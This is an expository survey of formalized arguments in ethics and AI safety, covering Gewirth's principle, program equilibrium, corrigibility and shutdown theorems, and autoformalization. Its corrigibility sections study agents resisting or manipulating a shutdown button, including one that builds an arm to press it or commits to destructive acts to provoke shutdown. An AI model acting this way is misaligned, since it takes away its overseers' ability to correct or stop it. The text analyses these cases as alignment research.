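| Having freedom and well-being is possible but not necessary (two axioms) | Added |
| If something ought to be the case, it ought to be possible | Added, but close to Gewirth's text |
| Someone interferes with something exactly if it is no longer possible | Added |

With these premises, the rest of the argument is short. I need freedom and well-being for every purpose, so they are necessarily good for me, and therefore I ought to have them. It must then be the case that my having them ought to be possible, so nobody ought to interfere, which is how the file defines having a right to them.

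The crucial step, from what is good for me to what ought to be the case, relies on the second added premise. Gewirth's critics would probably attack this premise first, because my needing something does not obviously give anyone else a duty. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say in the file's comments that it is the weakest such premise they could find.

The premise is actually extremely strong, because it implies that everything possible is necessarily good for everyone. In Carmo and Jones's logic, "*q* is obligatory given *p*" implies that *p* and *q* can be true together. So for anything possible, the premise implies that there is a world where that thing is necessarily good for the agent. But "necessarily" here means "true in every context", which does not vary from world to world, so anything necessarily good at one world is necessarily good at all of them.

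The Isabelle proof uses this shortcut. It derives that my purpose is good from the assumption that I act for it, but never uses the result. In the proof, freedom and well-being count as good for me simply because they are possible, whether or not I am an agent. But it is also possible for me to lack them, so the same reasoning shows that I ought to lack them. Nitpick still finds a model because this logic allows conflicting duties. This helped with Chisholm's puzzle, but here it hides a problem that would have been a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

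This doesn't refute Gewirth, since a better premise might connect the two halves of the argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report in *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations* that provers helped reveal hidden issues in Gewirth's reasoning, and the list of added premises is useful for that reason. But the theorem Isabelle checked gives little support to the original argument.

### Could the principle restrain an AI system?

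Before anyone had formalized Gewirth's argument, *Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) proposed using it to make artificial general intelligence safe. Kornai thinks no physical safeguard could be reliable enough, so the guarantee has to be mathematical. Even a superintelligent system cannot square the circle with ruler and compass, because a theorem rules it out. Kornai argues that if Gewirth's principle were also a theorem, it would bind every system that acts for purposes and can reason.

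The proposal challenges the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* attributes this thesis to Nick Bostrom. Kornai believes a flawless version of Gewirth's argument would defeat the thesis for all systems intelligent enough to understand the argument.

The comparison with mathematics doesn't work, however. Nobody can violate the theorem about groups, because it describes what can exist, whereas Gewirth's principle describes what agents ought to do. A logic of obligation has to allow for agents who don't do what they ought to, or it couldn't state Chisholm's puzzle. An AI system could therefore prove that it ought not to interfere with people, and interfere anyway, without making any theorem false.

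Kornai could reply that such a system would be irrational, but a valid argument only rules out accepting the premises while rejecting the conclusion. A system that does not accept that necessary goods ought to be realized can reject the conclusion without contradicting itself, and given what that premise implies in the Isabelle version, it would have good reason to do so. Even a system that accepts the premises needs a motive to act on the conclusion. Gewirth's argument might give one to an agent that cares about consistency, but an AI system might care more about its other goals.

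Kornai acknowledges much of this. An AI system might not recognize humans as agents, just as people rarely think of goldfish as agents. It might also refuse to be rational, and people often live with contradictions without much discomfort. Kornai's solution is a further theorem, that no system of reasoning can be more powerful than one containing Gewirth's proof unless it also contains the proof. Systems that respect the principle would then have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain the others. Without such a theorem, Kornai says, a formal proof would only help to design AI systems that voluntarily submit to ethical reasoning.

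Kornai still defended the proposal in a 2025 talk, *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, citing Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's work as a machine-verified proof. According to the talk, a system is bound by the principle as soon as it declares that it can reason and set its own goals. But this declaration does not commit a system to all nine axioms, and a system could avoid being bound by not making it.

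The further theorem would not close this gap either. A powerful reasoner can prove that the principle follows from the nine axioms without believing the axioms, just as an atheist can check Gödel's ontological proof. Kornai wants the principle to follow from logic alone, but none of the nine axioms is a truth of logic.

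## Proving results about idealized agents

Proving that agents ought to respect one another doesn't show that they will. Agent foundations, the branch of alignment research that studies idealized agents mathematically, avoids this gap by defining an agent exactly and proving how it behaves. But a theorem about shutdown is of little use unless real systems resemble the agent in it. *Agent foundations*, a post on the field, points out that ordinary mathematics, by contrast, doesn't require axioms to describe anything real.

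### Programs that read each other's code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies two programs that play the game of the psychological twins once, after each has received the other's source code. A pair of programs is a "program equilibrium" if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

A program that cooperates only when its opponent's code is identical to its own will cooperate with its copies, and no defector can exploit it. But adding even a comment to one copy makes both defect, a weakness that *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) discusses. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

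FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, that X cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise it defects. Arithmetic can express statements like this because numbers can encode programs and proofs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while FairBot cooperates.

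FairBot cooperates with itself, although mutual defection also seems consistent with its definition. The proof uses Löb's theorem, which states that for any statement *p*, if arithmetic proves "if *p* is provable, then *p*", then arithmetic proves *p*. Let *p* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By definition, FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent does, and here the opponent is FairBot. So arithmetic proves "if *p* is provable, then *p*", and by Löb's theorem it proves *p*. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft.

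The argument also works for two FairBots written in different programming languages. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so mutual cooperation is the best result anyone can get against it, and neither player can gain by switching to another program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats this analysis for recent work on multi-agent systems.

### Working out a match mechanically

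We can find the result of a particular match without Löb's theorem by using a model of provability logic. In this logic, □*p* means "arithmetic proves *p*". The model is a chain of worlds numbered from 0, and □*p* is true at a world if *p* is true at all lower-numbered worlds. World 0 has none below it, so every statement that begins with □ is true there. It represents the possibility that arithmetic is contradictory and proves everything, which arithmetic cannot rule out by itself.

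Arithmetic proves a statement about a match if the statement is true at every world. The statement is actually true if it is true at all worlds from some point on.

When two copies of FairBot, A and B, play each other, A cooperates exactly if □(B cooperates), and B cooperates exactly if □(A cooperates).

1. At world 0, both boxed statements are trivially true, so both players cooperate.
2. At world 1, the only lower world is 0, where both cooperate. So both cooperate again.
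3. The same reasoning applies at every higher world, so they cooperate.

Now replace B with DefectBot, which always defects. FairBot cooperates exactly if □(DefectBot cooperates).

1. At world 0, the boxed statement is trivially true, so FairBot cooperates.
2. At world 1, it is false, because DefectBot defects at world 0. So FairBot defects.
3. It remains false at every higher world, so FairBot defects.

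| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | True | True | True | Cooperates |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | True | False | False | Defects |

The method works for all "modal agents", which are programs whose choices depend only on what can be proved in arithmetic about the opponent's behaviour toward them and toward simpler modal agents. Once a boxed statement is false at one world, it is false at all higher ones, so it can change only once. If no boxed statement changes between one world and the next, none ever will. A match with five boxed statements therefore settles by world 5. This means a program can always determine the result of a match. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checked its results.

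### PrudentBot and the limits of search

Because every match between modal agents is decidable, a computer could generate many of them, play them against one another and keep the best. Barasz and colleagues instead designed their preferred agent themselves, after noticing that FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot. They disliked this because CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, so FairBot could defect against it without penalty.

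PrudentBot cooperates with X only if two conditions hold:

- Arithmetic proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Arithmetic, with the added assumption that arithmetic is consistent, proves that X defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself meet both conditions. The added assumption of consistency is necessary because arithmetic alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is false at world 0 in the table, and assuming consistency excludes world 0.

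A search through the simplest agents, which consider only how an opponent treats them, would not have found PrudentBot. If arithmetic proves that such an agent cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The agent then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it cooperates with both. Someone had to think of testing how the opponent treats a third party. A search that included such tests could have found PrudentBot, but only with a criterion that ranked it above FairBot.

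Such a criterion is hard to find. Whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal opponent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. For example, "TrollBot" cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards behaviour that seems foolish. An agent's score therefore depends on which opponents are in the tournament. Barasz and colleagues considered PrudentBot good enough for the opponents one might expect to encounter, but left open whether this reasoning could be formalized.

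Their case against FairBot was informal too. If you have a cold, you could describe the virus as cooperating with you, because it doesn't mutate into a form that puts you in hospital. Few people would cooperate in return by infecting their friends. The example is deliberately silly, but it supports their view that an agent should not reward everything that happens to treat it well.

Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial, and that even versions with a limit on proof length might need impossibly long computations. Still, this problem is about as well suited to a machine as any in agent foundations, because the definitions are exact, the researchers agree on what counts as cooperation, and a program can calculate every result.

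### A utility function for the shutdown button

Corrigibility is much harder to define. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduce it to a small model with three steps. The agent acts, people press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a function U that meets five conditions:

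1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximizes U_N.

The obvious solution, using U_S if someone presses the button and U_N if nobody does, gives the agent an incentive to control whether the button is pressed. If normal operation is worth 10 and shutting down on command is worth 2, the agent will give up some utility to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent will give up some utility to get someone to press it, and might do harm on purpose to provoke this.

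Soares and colleagues therefore examine "utility indifference", an idea of Stuart Armstrong's. It adds a correction *f* that depends on the agent's first action *a*:

```
U = U_N            if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a)     if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]
```

E stands for the expected value. The correction makes both cases equally good on average, whatever the agent does first. It doesn't affect the second action, so the agent still shuts down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues also prove that the agent will not accept any loss just to make a button press more or less likely.

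This does not satisfy conditions 2 and 3, though it seems to. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The correction raises the value of the pressed case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. In a more dangerous setting, it might commit itself to behaving destructively after any bad news, so that people would shut it down.

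The theorem is correct, but it covers only manipulation that looks disadvantageous to an agent that assumes nobody will press the button. Building the arm looks advantageous on that assumption, so the theorem does not cover it. A proof assistant would have accepted the theorem without revealing this problem. A model finder could probably have found the coin example, which has only two actions and four possible observations, but only if someone had already written a better definition of manipulation. Soares and colleagues had warned that their definition was neither necessary nor sufficient.

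Condition 4 fails too. An agent that writes software for heavy machinery would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery obey shutdown commands, because the correction compensates the agent for any harm in the shutdown case.

The proofs take a few lines each. Most of the work lay in choosing the conditions and thinking of cases such as the arm, and the remaining doubts are about the conditions. Soares and colleagues ask how much an agent should sacrifice under condition 5 to meet condition 4. Sacrificing everything would be bad, because the agent might then spend all its resources checking that it can still shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an agent that is halfway through constructing a building.

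Later researchers found utility functions that meet the conditions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) presents agents that provably satisfy all five conditions and a sixth, but describes a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than one would like. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives a method for making nearly any goal corrigible without loss of performance. It relies on predictions of the reward the agent would receive if it could prevent changes to its goal without penalty. Other researchers reject one of the conditions. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that want to shut down, arguing that such an agent would switch itself off if it escaped human control, instead of harming anyone.

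### Thornley's three theorems

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts with conditions that seem harmless, rather than with a proposed agent, and proves that agents satisfying those conditions will often interfere with the shutdown button.

In the setting of the first theorem, an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of a shutdown under these options is 50%, 10% and 90% respectively. If it prefers to keep running, it tries to prevent the press, and if it prefers to shut down, it tries to get the button pressed.

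The second theorem shows how hard it is to have neither preference. If an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long life, there are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and it prefers more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of these pairs. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 4, it must prefer a long life with 5 facts to that short life.

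The third theorem is about patience. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and carrying on, and would give up one fact today to discover three more tomorrow. It then prefers discovering one fact fewer today and three more tomorrow to shutting down tomorrow, so it is willing to give up a fact today to avoid the shutdown. By similar reasoning, it is also willing to give up facts to cause a shutdown, and more patient agents will give up more.

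Thornley uses the theorems as a list of options, since any agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one condition.

| Condition | What it requires | Prospects for giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | A preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | Some promise; utility indifference does this |
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its own next choice | The agent could hardly be useful |
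| Indifference to attempted manipulation | The agent does not care whether it tried to manipulate the button, only about what else happens | Hard to train reliably |
| Indifference between shifted lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference | Unclear how this would help |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Unclear how this would help |
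| Better chances | A higher chance of the preferred result is better | The agent could hardly act sensibly |
| Completeness (second and third theorems) | Of any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other | Thornley's own choice |

An agent with incomplete preferences can have a "preferential gap" between two options. This differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option need not make the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between lives of the same length, so that it has no reason to make its life longer or shorter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related case for incomplete preferences.

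Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of roughly this kind in small grid worlds, where the agents collect coins and can press a button that delays their shutdown. In an example that Thorstad discusses, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects every coin. The trained agent chooses at random between a short and a long game, and would still do so if the long game offered a thousand times as many coins. Thorstad thinks this gives up a lot for safety. But Thornley wants to avoid agents that delay their shutdown whenever they gain by it. The two agree about how the trained agent behaves but disagree about whether it should behave that way.

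Thorstad also accepts the first theorem but disputes its relevance. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes would likewise not be indifferent to manipulating the button once someone has asked it to shut down. The request would also be evidence that carrying on is dangerous. Thornley replies, in effect, that "button manipulation" is a complicated concept and that nobody could be confident of having trained a strong enough aversion to it. No proof from the seven conditions can resolve this disagreement, because it is about training.

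Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Suppose an agent ends up with a reward function that favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation. If we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, the new function favours carrying on, provided the agent is patient enough. If the situation offers many such states, most of the resulting functions oppose shutdown. The conclusion that the agent will probably resist shutdown assumes that training makes all reward functions that fit the training data equally likely. Thorstad replies that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

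### Rewarding deference

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, another simple model of shutdown. An assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. In the original version, an assistant that is unsure what the person wants has a reason to wait, because the person's decision is evidence about that. But as the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* puts it, "where there's a proof there's also an assumption". Ryan Carey and others showed that the result can fail if the assistant's model of the situation is wrong.

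Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes waiting valuable by definition. The assistant's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, and the first has the largest weight:

1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. **Switch access:** a penalty for changing the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything the assistant says is true, −1 otherwise.
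4. **Caution:** a penalty for changing how well other goals could be achieved.
5. **The task itself.**

Nayebi's first theorem states that the best policy always waits for approval. Waiting scores two points more on deference than acting does, and Nayebi sets the weights so that the other terms can't outweigh this difference. The result therefore follows mostly from how the objective is defined. The game ends the round once the assistant has waited and the person has answered "off", so the theorem doesn't cover an assistant that hears "off" and carries on, a possibility that matters in practice. The truthfulness term also doesn't penalize an assistant for misleading people with carefully selected truths.

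In a workshop version, Nayebi calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. Soares and colleagues had rejected a similar approach ten years earlier. They compared adding penalties for deception to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, and wanted instead an agent with no incentive to deceive.

Another of Nayebi's theorems covers many rounds and allows for terms that the assistant has learned imperfectly. One surprisingly restrictive assumption is that three safety margins all exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ). Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much as a reward now, and M is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by the largest possible task utility.

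1. The margin for caution is smaller than the fourth weight.
2. The first three weights are larger than the fourth, so M is more than four times the fourth weight.
3. The fourth weight must therefore exceed 8γ/(1 − γ) times itself.
4. This requires γ to be less than 1/9.

A reward three steps away would then count for less than one seven-hundredth of a reward now. Thornley says that an agent with no patience at all would seem to be "flailing wildly", and this agent would be close to that. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1, but this would make M even larger compared with the fourth weight. A solver that handles arithmetic, like the one used for voting rules that involve chance, should be able to find such a restriction as soon as someone enters the assumptions. This is a good use of a machine because it doesn't require anyone to agree on what corrigibility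 is.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever violate the corrigibility conditions. For any computer program, one can construct an agent that violates them if and only if the program eventually stops, and no general method can predict whether programs stop. Modal agents avoid this problem because their definition allows a narrower range of agents. Nayebi thinks developers are unlikely to restrict themselves to a class of agents that a program can fully analyse, and instead proposes checking behaviour over a limited number of steps, which a program can do efficiently.

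### What machines have checked and proved

Machines have also checked or proved several results that agent foundations uses or studies. One is the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which explains why so many of these models assume a utility function. It states that an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, including completeness, transitivity and independence, if and only if some utility function represents the agent as maximizing expected utility. Parsert and Kaliszyk checked the theorem in Isabelle in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018). People had proved it decades earlier, so the formal check added certainty and a precise record of what each step of the proof depends on.

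In *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, Freer (2026) used AI assistance to check Bruno de Finetti's theorem, an older result from the foundations of probability. The theorem shows that if the order of an infinite sequence of observations makes no difference to their probability, the sequence behaves like repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. The Lean version contains three separate proofs, which served as a check on one another.

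In a more recent case, language models found a proof that people had looked for and failed to find. John Wentworth and David Lorell study "natural latents", which are summaries of what two observations have in common. Two photographs of the same street might share the fact that it is raining. The researchers hope that such summaries can explain why different minds, including AI systems, form the same concepts. A good summary Λ of two observations X and Y should meet two requirements:

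- Once you know Λ, X tells you nothing more about Y.
- X and Y each contain, on their own, all the information about Λ that they contain together.

A *deterministic* natural latent meets a stricter version of the second requirement, under which X and Y each determine the value of Λ on their own. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a summary approximately meets the ordinary requirements, there is also one that approximately meets the strict ones. They offered a bounty for a proof and spent most of four months on the problem. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they announced a proof and said it had brought new insights. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found an invalid step in the proof.

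In 2026, after about a month of trying different methods, Lorell got language models to write a proof in Lean. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that the best deterministic summary has a total error at most C times that of any ordinary one. The new proof gave C as 1,771, compared with 9 in the failed proof, and Lorell described the new proof as unfit for human readers. Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses the conjecture correctly. However, another researcher had independently formalized the conjecture by hand, and the proof worked for that version too after small adjustments.

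Other people, also using AI systems, soon reduced the constant to 698, then 96, then less than 7. Lorell's experiments had suggested a true value of about 1.84, but a computer calculation showed that it must be greater than 2.

A language model also helped to vary the conjecture. One researcher would have preferred a theorem that did not add the errors together, so that the deterministic summary would have to meet the first requirement at least as well as the ordinary one, and only the error in the second could grow. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a coin toss and Y an unreliable copy of it. An ordinary summary can reveal X one time in a hundred, at random, and otherwise reveal nothing. A deterministic summary cannot use chance in this way, so it either reveals nothing and fails the first requirement by slightly more than the ordinary summary does, or reveals something and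 has an error in the second at least a hundred times as large. Replacing one time in a hundred with one in a thousand makes the ratio ten times larger, so no constant factor can bound the growth in error. The researcher agreed that the preferred version was false, and the model also proposed a different strengthening that avoids the problem.

People had supplied the definitions, the conjecture and the reasons for caring about it. One contributor said the problem had been a fun challenge but was not particularly important to the wider research programme. Lorell still wants a proof that people can understand, because the point of the original attempt was to learn something about natural latents, and a proof nobody can follow doesn't help much with that.

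## Translating arguments into formal statements

In all the cases so far, people decided which formula should stand for which sentence before running a prover. Some of the worst mistakes occurred at this step. Singh's formula for "well-formed" maxims prohibited far too much, and one premise in the Isabelle version of Gewirth's argument made everything possible good, but the provers accepted both. Provers can help by testing translations that people propose, and language models can propose translations themselves.

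### Computational hermeneutics

David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller use provers to choose among different readings of a text, a method they call computational hermeneutics. They demonstrate it in an article in Silvestre and Béziau's *Formal Approaches to the Ontological Argument* (2018), a special issue of a logic journal. The method is a loop:

1. List the argument's premises and conclusions in English, along with any sentences that should *not* follow.
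2. Choose a logic.
3. Write each sentence as a formula, and have the programs check whether the conclusions follow and whether the premises are consistent.
4. If something is wrong, change a formula, a definition or the logic, or add a premise that the author may have taken for granted. Then test again.
5. Stop when further changes bring no significant improvement.

Testing one change with pen and paper may take several minutes or much longer. Isabelle can often do it in a few seconds, so a researcher can try hundreds of versions.

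The method relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, that we should interpret other people in a way that maximizes agreement with them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller apply this to arguments by assuming that the conclusion follows from the premises, so they discard any reading on which it doesn't.

### Lowe's argument in seven versions

Their example is an ontological argument by E. J. Lowe. It starts from abstract beings such as numbers, which exist in every possible world. Lowe holds that they depend on something concrete, for instance a mind, and concludes that some concrete being exists in every possible world too. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

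1. God is by definition a necessary concrete being.
2. Some necessary abstract beings exist.
3. All abstract beings are dependent.
4. All dependent beings depend for their existence on independent beings.
5. No contingent being can explain the existence of a necessary being.
6. The existence of any dependent being needs an explanation.
7. Dependent beings of any kind cannot explain their own existence.
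8. Only the beings on which a dependent being depends can explain its existence.

A being is necessary if it exists in every possible world, and contingent if it exists in some but not all of them. "Abstract" means "not concrete".

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller first translated the premises almost word for word. Nitpick found a model, so the premises are consistent, and Sledgehammer proved some of Lowe's intermediate conclusions. But Nitpick also found a countermodel to the main conclusion, even in S5.

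The premises don't guarantee that the independent thing a number depends on also explains the number. Premise 4 guarantees only that a number depends on something independent, and premise 6 guarantees only that something explains the number. Suppose there are two possible worlds, one with a stone and one with a tree, and the numbers 1 and 2 exist in both. In each world, the two numbers depend on each other and on the concrete object there. The numbers also explain each other, while the stone and the tree explain nothing. All the premises are true in this countermodel, but no concrete being exists in both worlds.

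Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added assumptions to rule out other features of the countermodels that Nitpick found. In one countermodel, a being was abstract in one world and concrete in another, so they added that whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract. In another, something was concrete in a world where it did not exist, so they added that whatever is concrete exists. They also strengthened the logic, and Sledgehammer then found a proof that uses the assumption that accessibility is symmetric.

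Each addition sounds reasonable, but together they imply that every concrete being exists necessarily:

1. Suppose the stone is concrete in our world, and consider any world accessible from ours.
2. If the stone were abstract there, it would also be abstract in every world accessible from there. By symmetry this includes ours, where it is concrete. So the stone is concrete there too.
3. Whatever is concrete exists, so the stone exists there.

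The stone is therefore a necessary concrete being, and by premise 1 it is God. Sledgehammer's proof uses premises 2 to 4 and the additions, but none of the premises about explanation. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked for two unwanted consequences, modal collapse and the claim that everything exists in every world, and Nitpick refuted both. They did not check whether concrete things could still be contingent, which Lowe explicitly allows.

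They went on to try five more versions.

| Version | Main change | Reason | What the proof needs besides the premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Closest to the wording | No proof, even in S5 |
| 2 | Abstract beings are necessarily abstract; concrete beings exist | To exclude countermodels | Symmetric accessibility |
| 3 | "Explains" is the reverse of "depends on"; premises 6–8 dropped | To study how the two concepts interact | Every world is accessible from itself |
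| 4 | If *x* depends on *y*, then necessarily *x* exists only if *y* does; premises 5–8 dropped | To avoid the obscure concept of explanation | Nothing |
| 5 | "Necessary" is a simple label, without possible worlds; "explains" as in version 3 | To test whether the argument is really modal | Nothing; first-order logic is enough |
| 6 | God is *necessarily concrete*; necessary beings are necessarily abstract or necessarily concrete | To make the argument modal again | Every world is accessible from itself |
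| 7 | Necessary beings are necessarily either abstract or concrete | To fit the intuitive concept better | Symmetric accessibility; abstract beings are necessarily abstract |

Version 3 closes the gap, because whatever a number depends on now also explains it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller think this version may be the closest to Lowe's original formulation. But they also quote Lowe's statement that explanation is "not simply the inverse of existential dependence", so Version 3 attributes to him a claim he rejected.

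Version 4 has an especially simple proof. The number 7 exists in every world and depends on some independent being. That being exists wherever 7 does, so it also exists in every world and is therefore necessary. It is also concrete, because all abstract beings are dependent. The new premise is one half of a definition that Lowe gave for illustration but did not use in the argument. The full definition would make the premises inconsistent, because every being exists only if it exists, so every being would depend on itself and none would be independent.

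Fuenmayor and Benzmüller took premise 7 to mean that no dependent being explains itself, and none of the seven versions uses a different reading. The premise could also mean that dependent beings cannot explain the existence of dependent beings in general, which would prevent two numbers from explaining each other. Whatever explains a number would then have to be independent, therefore concrete, and, by premise 5, necessary. This reading needs no change to the other premises, only the assumption that whatever exists is possible. Provers can test it in seconds once somebody has proposed it.

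### What charity rewards

Adding the premise "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion" makes any argument valid, so charitable interpretation needs limits. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also ask for consistency, simplicity and premises that don't beg the question, but version 2 shows that a bad reading can pass the checks people think of running.

In *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2020) apply the method to a debate about the ethics of climate engineering, where speakers leave even more unsaid than philosophers do. They presume that an argument is valid unless they have solid evidence otherwise, so any weakness must be in its premises, including unstated ones. This can be useful because it turns a gap in the argument into a premise that people can discuss. In the toy argument about power-seeking, that premise was that every agent seeks power if power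 would help it. But the benefit depends on people noticing how strong the added premise is, and they could miss this in version 2, where the additions look like harmless remarks about the word "concrete".

One remedy is to test a translation on more than one argument. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller cite two criteria from the philosophers Peregrin and Svoboda. A formula is *reliable* if the arguments it makes valid are also intuitively correct in English. It is more *ambitious* if it makes more of the good English arguments valid. Version 2 is unreliable because it makes "this stone is concrete, so it exists in every possible world" valid. A program could check a long list of such arguments after every change, but people would have to judge which ones are good.

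### Proofs are becoming cheap

Language models have made computer-checked proofs much faster to write. Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, finished in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

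Both projects had a human proof to follow, but VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science, had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson reports in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November, both with versions in Lean. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix, which is not true of the determinant.

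In all three cases, mathematicians had agreed on what to prove long before any agent started. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2, and few people would argue about how to write this in Lean. Arguments about corrigibility lack an agreed statement of this kind.

### Scoring a translation

Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal text into a formal language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers on it, covering mathematics, planning, logic programming and other fields. It distinguishes the goal of preserving the relevant meaning from the test a computer runs to estimate whether a translation meets that goal. *AIProver* (2026) applies a similar distinction to Lean. Lean can verify that a translation is well-formed and that its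 proof has no gaps, but a judge has to decide whether the translation is faithful.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, describe three kinds of tests:

- Compare the translation with a formal version that people already trust.
- Translate it back into English and compare the result with the original. Errors can disappear on the way back.
- Have a language model compare the English and the formal statement directly.

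Two statements can be logically equivalent and still mean different things. This limits the check that seems most rigorous, in which a prover tests whether a formal statement is equivalent to a trusted version. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* that "1 + 1 = 2" is logically equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean can now prove both, so it can also prove that each implies the other.

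Yu and colleagues collected 50 pairs of unrelated theorems. BEq+, a checker that looks for proofs that two statements are equivalent, accepted 94–96% of the pairs as matching translations. Stronger provers can make these false matches more common. Among 2,236 pairs that an existing benchmark labels as different, BEq+ accepted 2 with its default settings and 16 when a language model helped it search for proofs.

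The same problem arises in philosophy. In Oppenheimer and Zalta's 1991 logic, Premise 2 of Anselm's argument is equivalent to the conclusion that God exists in reality. A checker based on logical equivalence would accept either as a translation of the other, leaving no way to ask whether Premise 2 begs the question.

Language models make different mistakes as judges. Yu and colleagues made small changes to 50 statements, such as restricting a claim about all groups to groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter. LeanScorer, a scoring system that uses a language model, accepted 42% of the changed statements. Yu and colleagues' own checker separately compares a statement's assumptions and conclusions with those of a trusted formal version. It accepted none of the changed statements and none of the unrelated theorems. But it accepted fewer than 60% of 787 faithful translations,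 and a new argument has no trusted formal version to compare against.

Even people disagree about what counts as the same statement. The benchmark labels 1,127 other pairs as equivalent, and Yu and colleagues rejected 340 of these labels. In one rejected pair, one statement is about odd natural numbers and the other is about odd integers, which can be negative.

### Common errors

Formal languages sometimes differ from ordinary notation in ways that are easy to miss. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because there are no negative natural numbers. A statement that relies on subtraction can therefore look right and compile but mean something other than what was intended. Wang and colleagues distinguish 28 kinds of translation error, including missing assumptions, wrong ranges, and confusion of "for all" with "there is".

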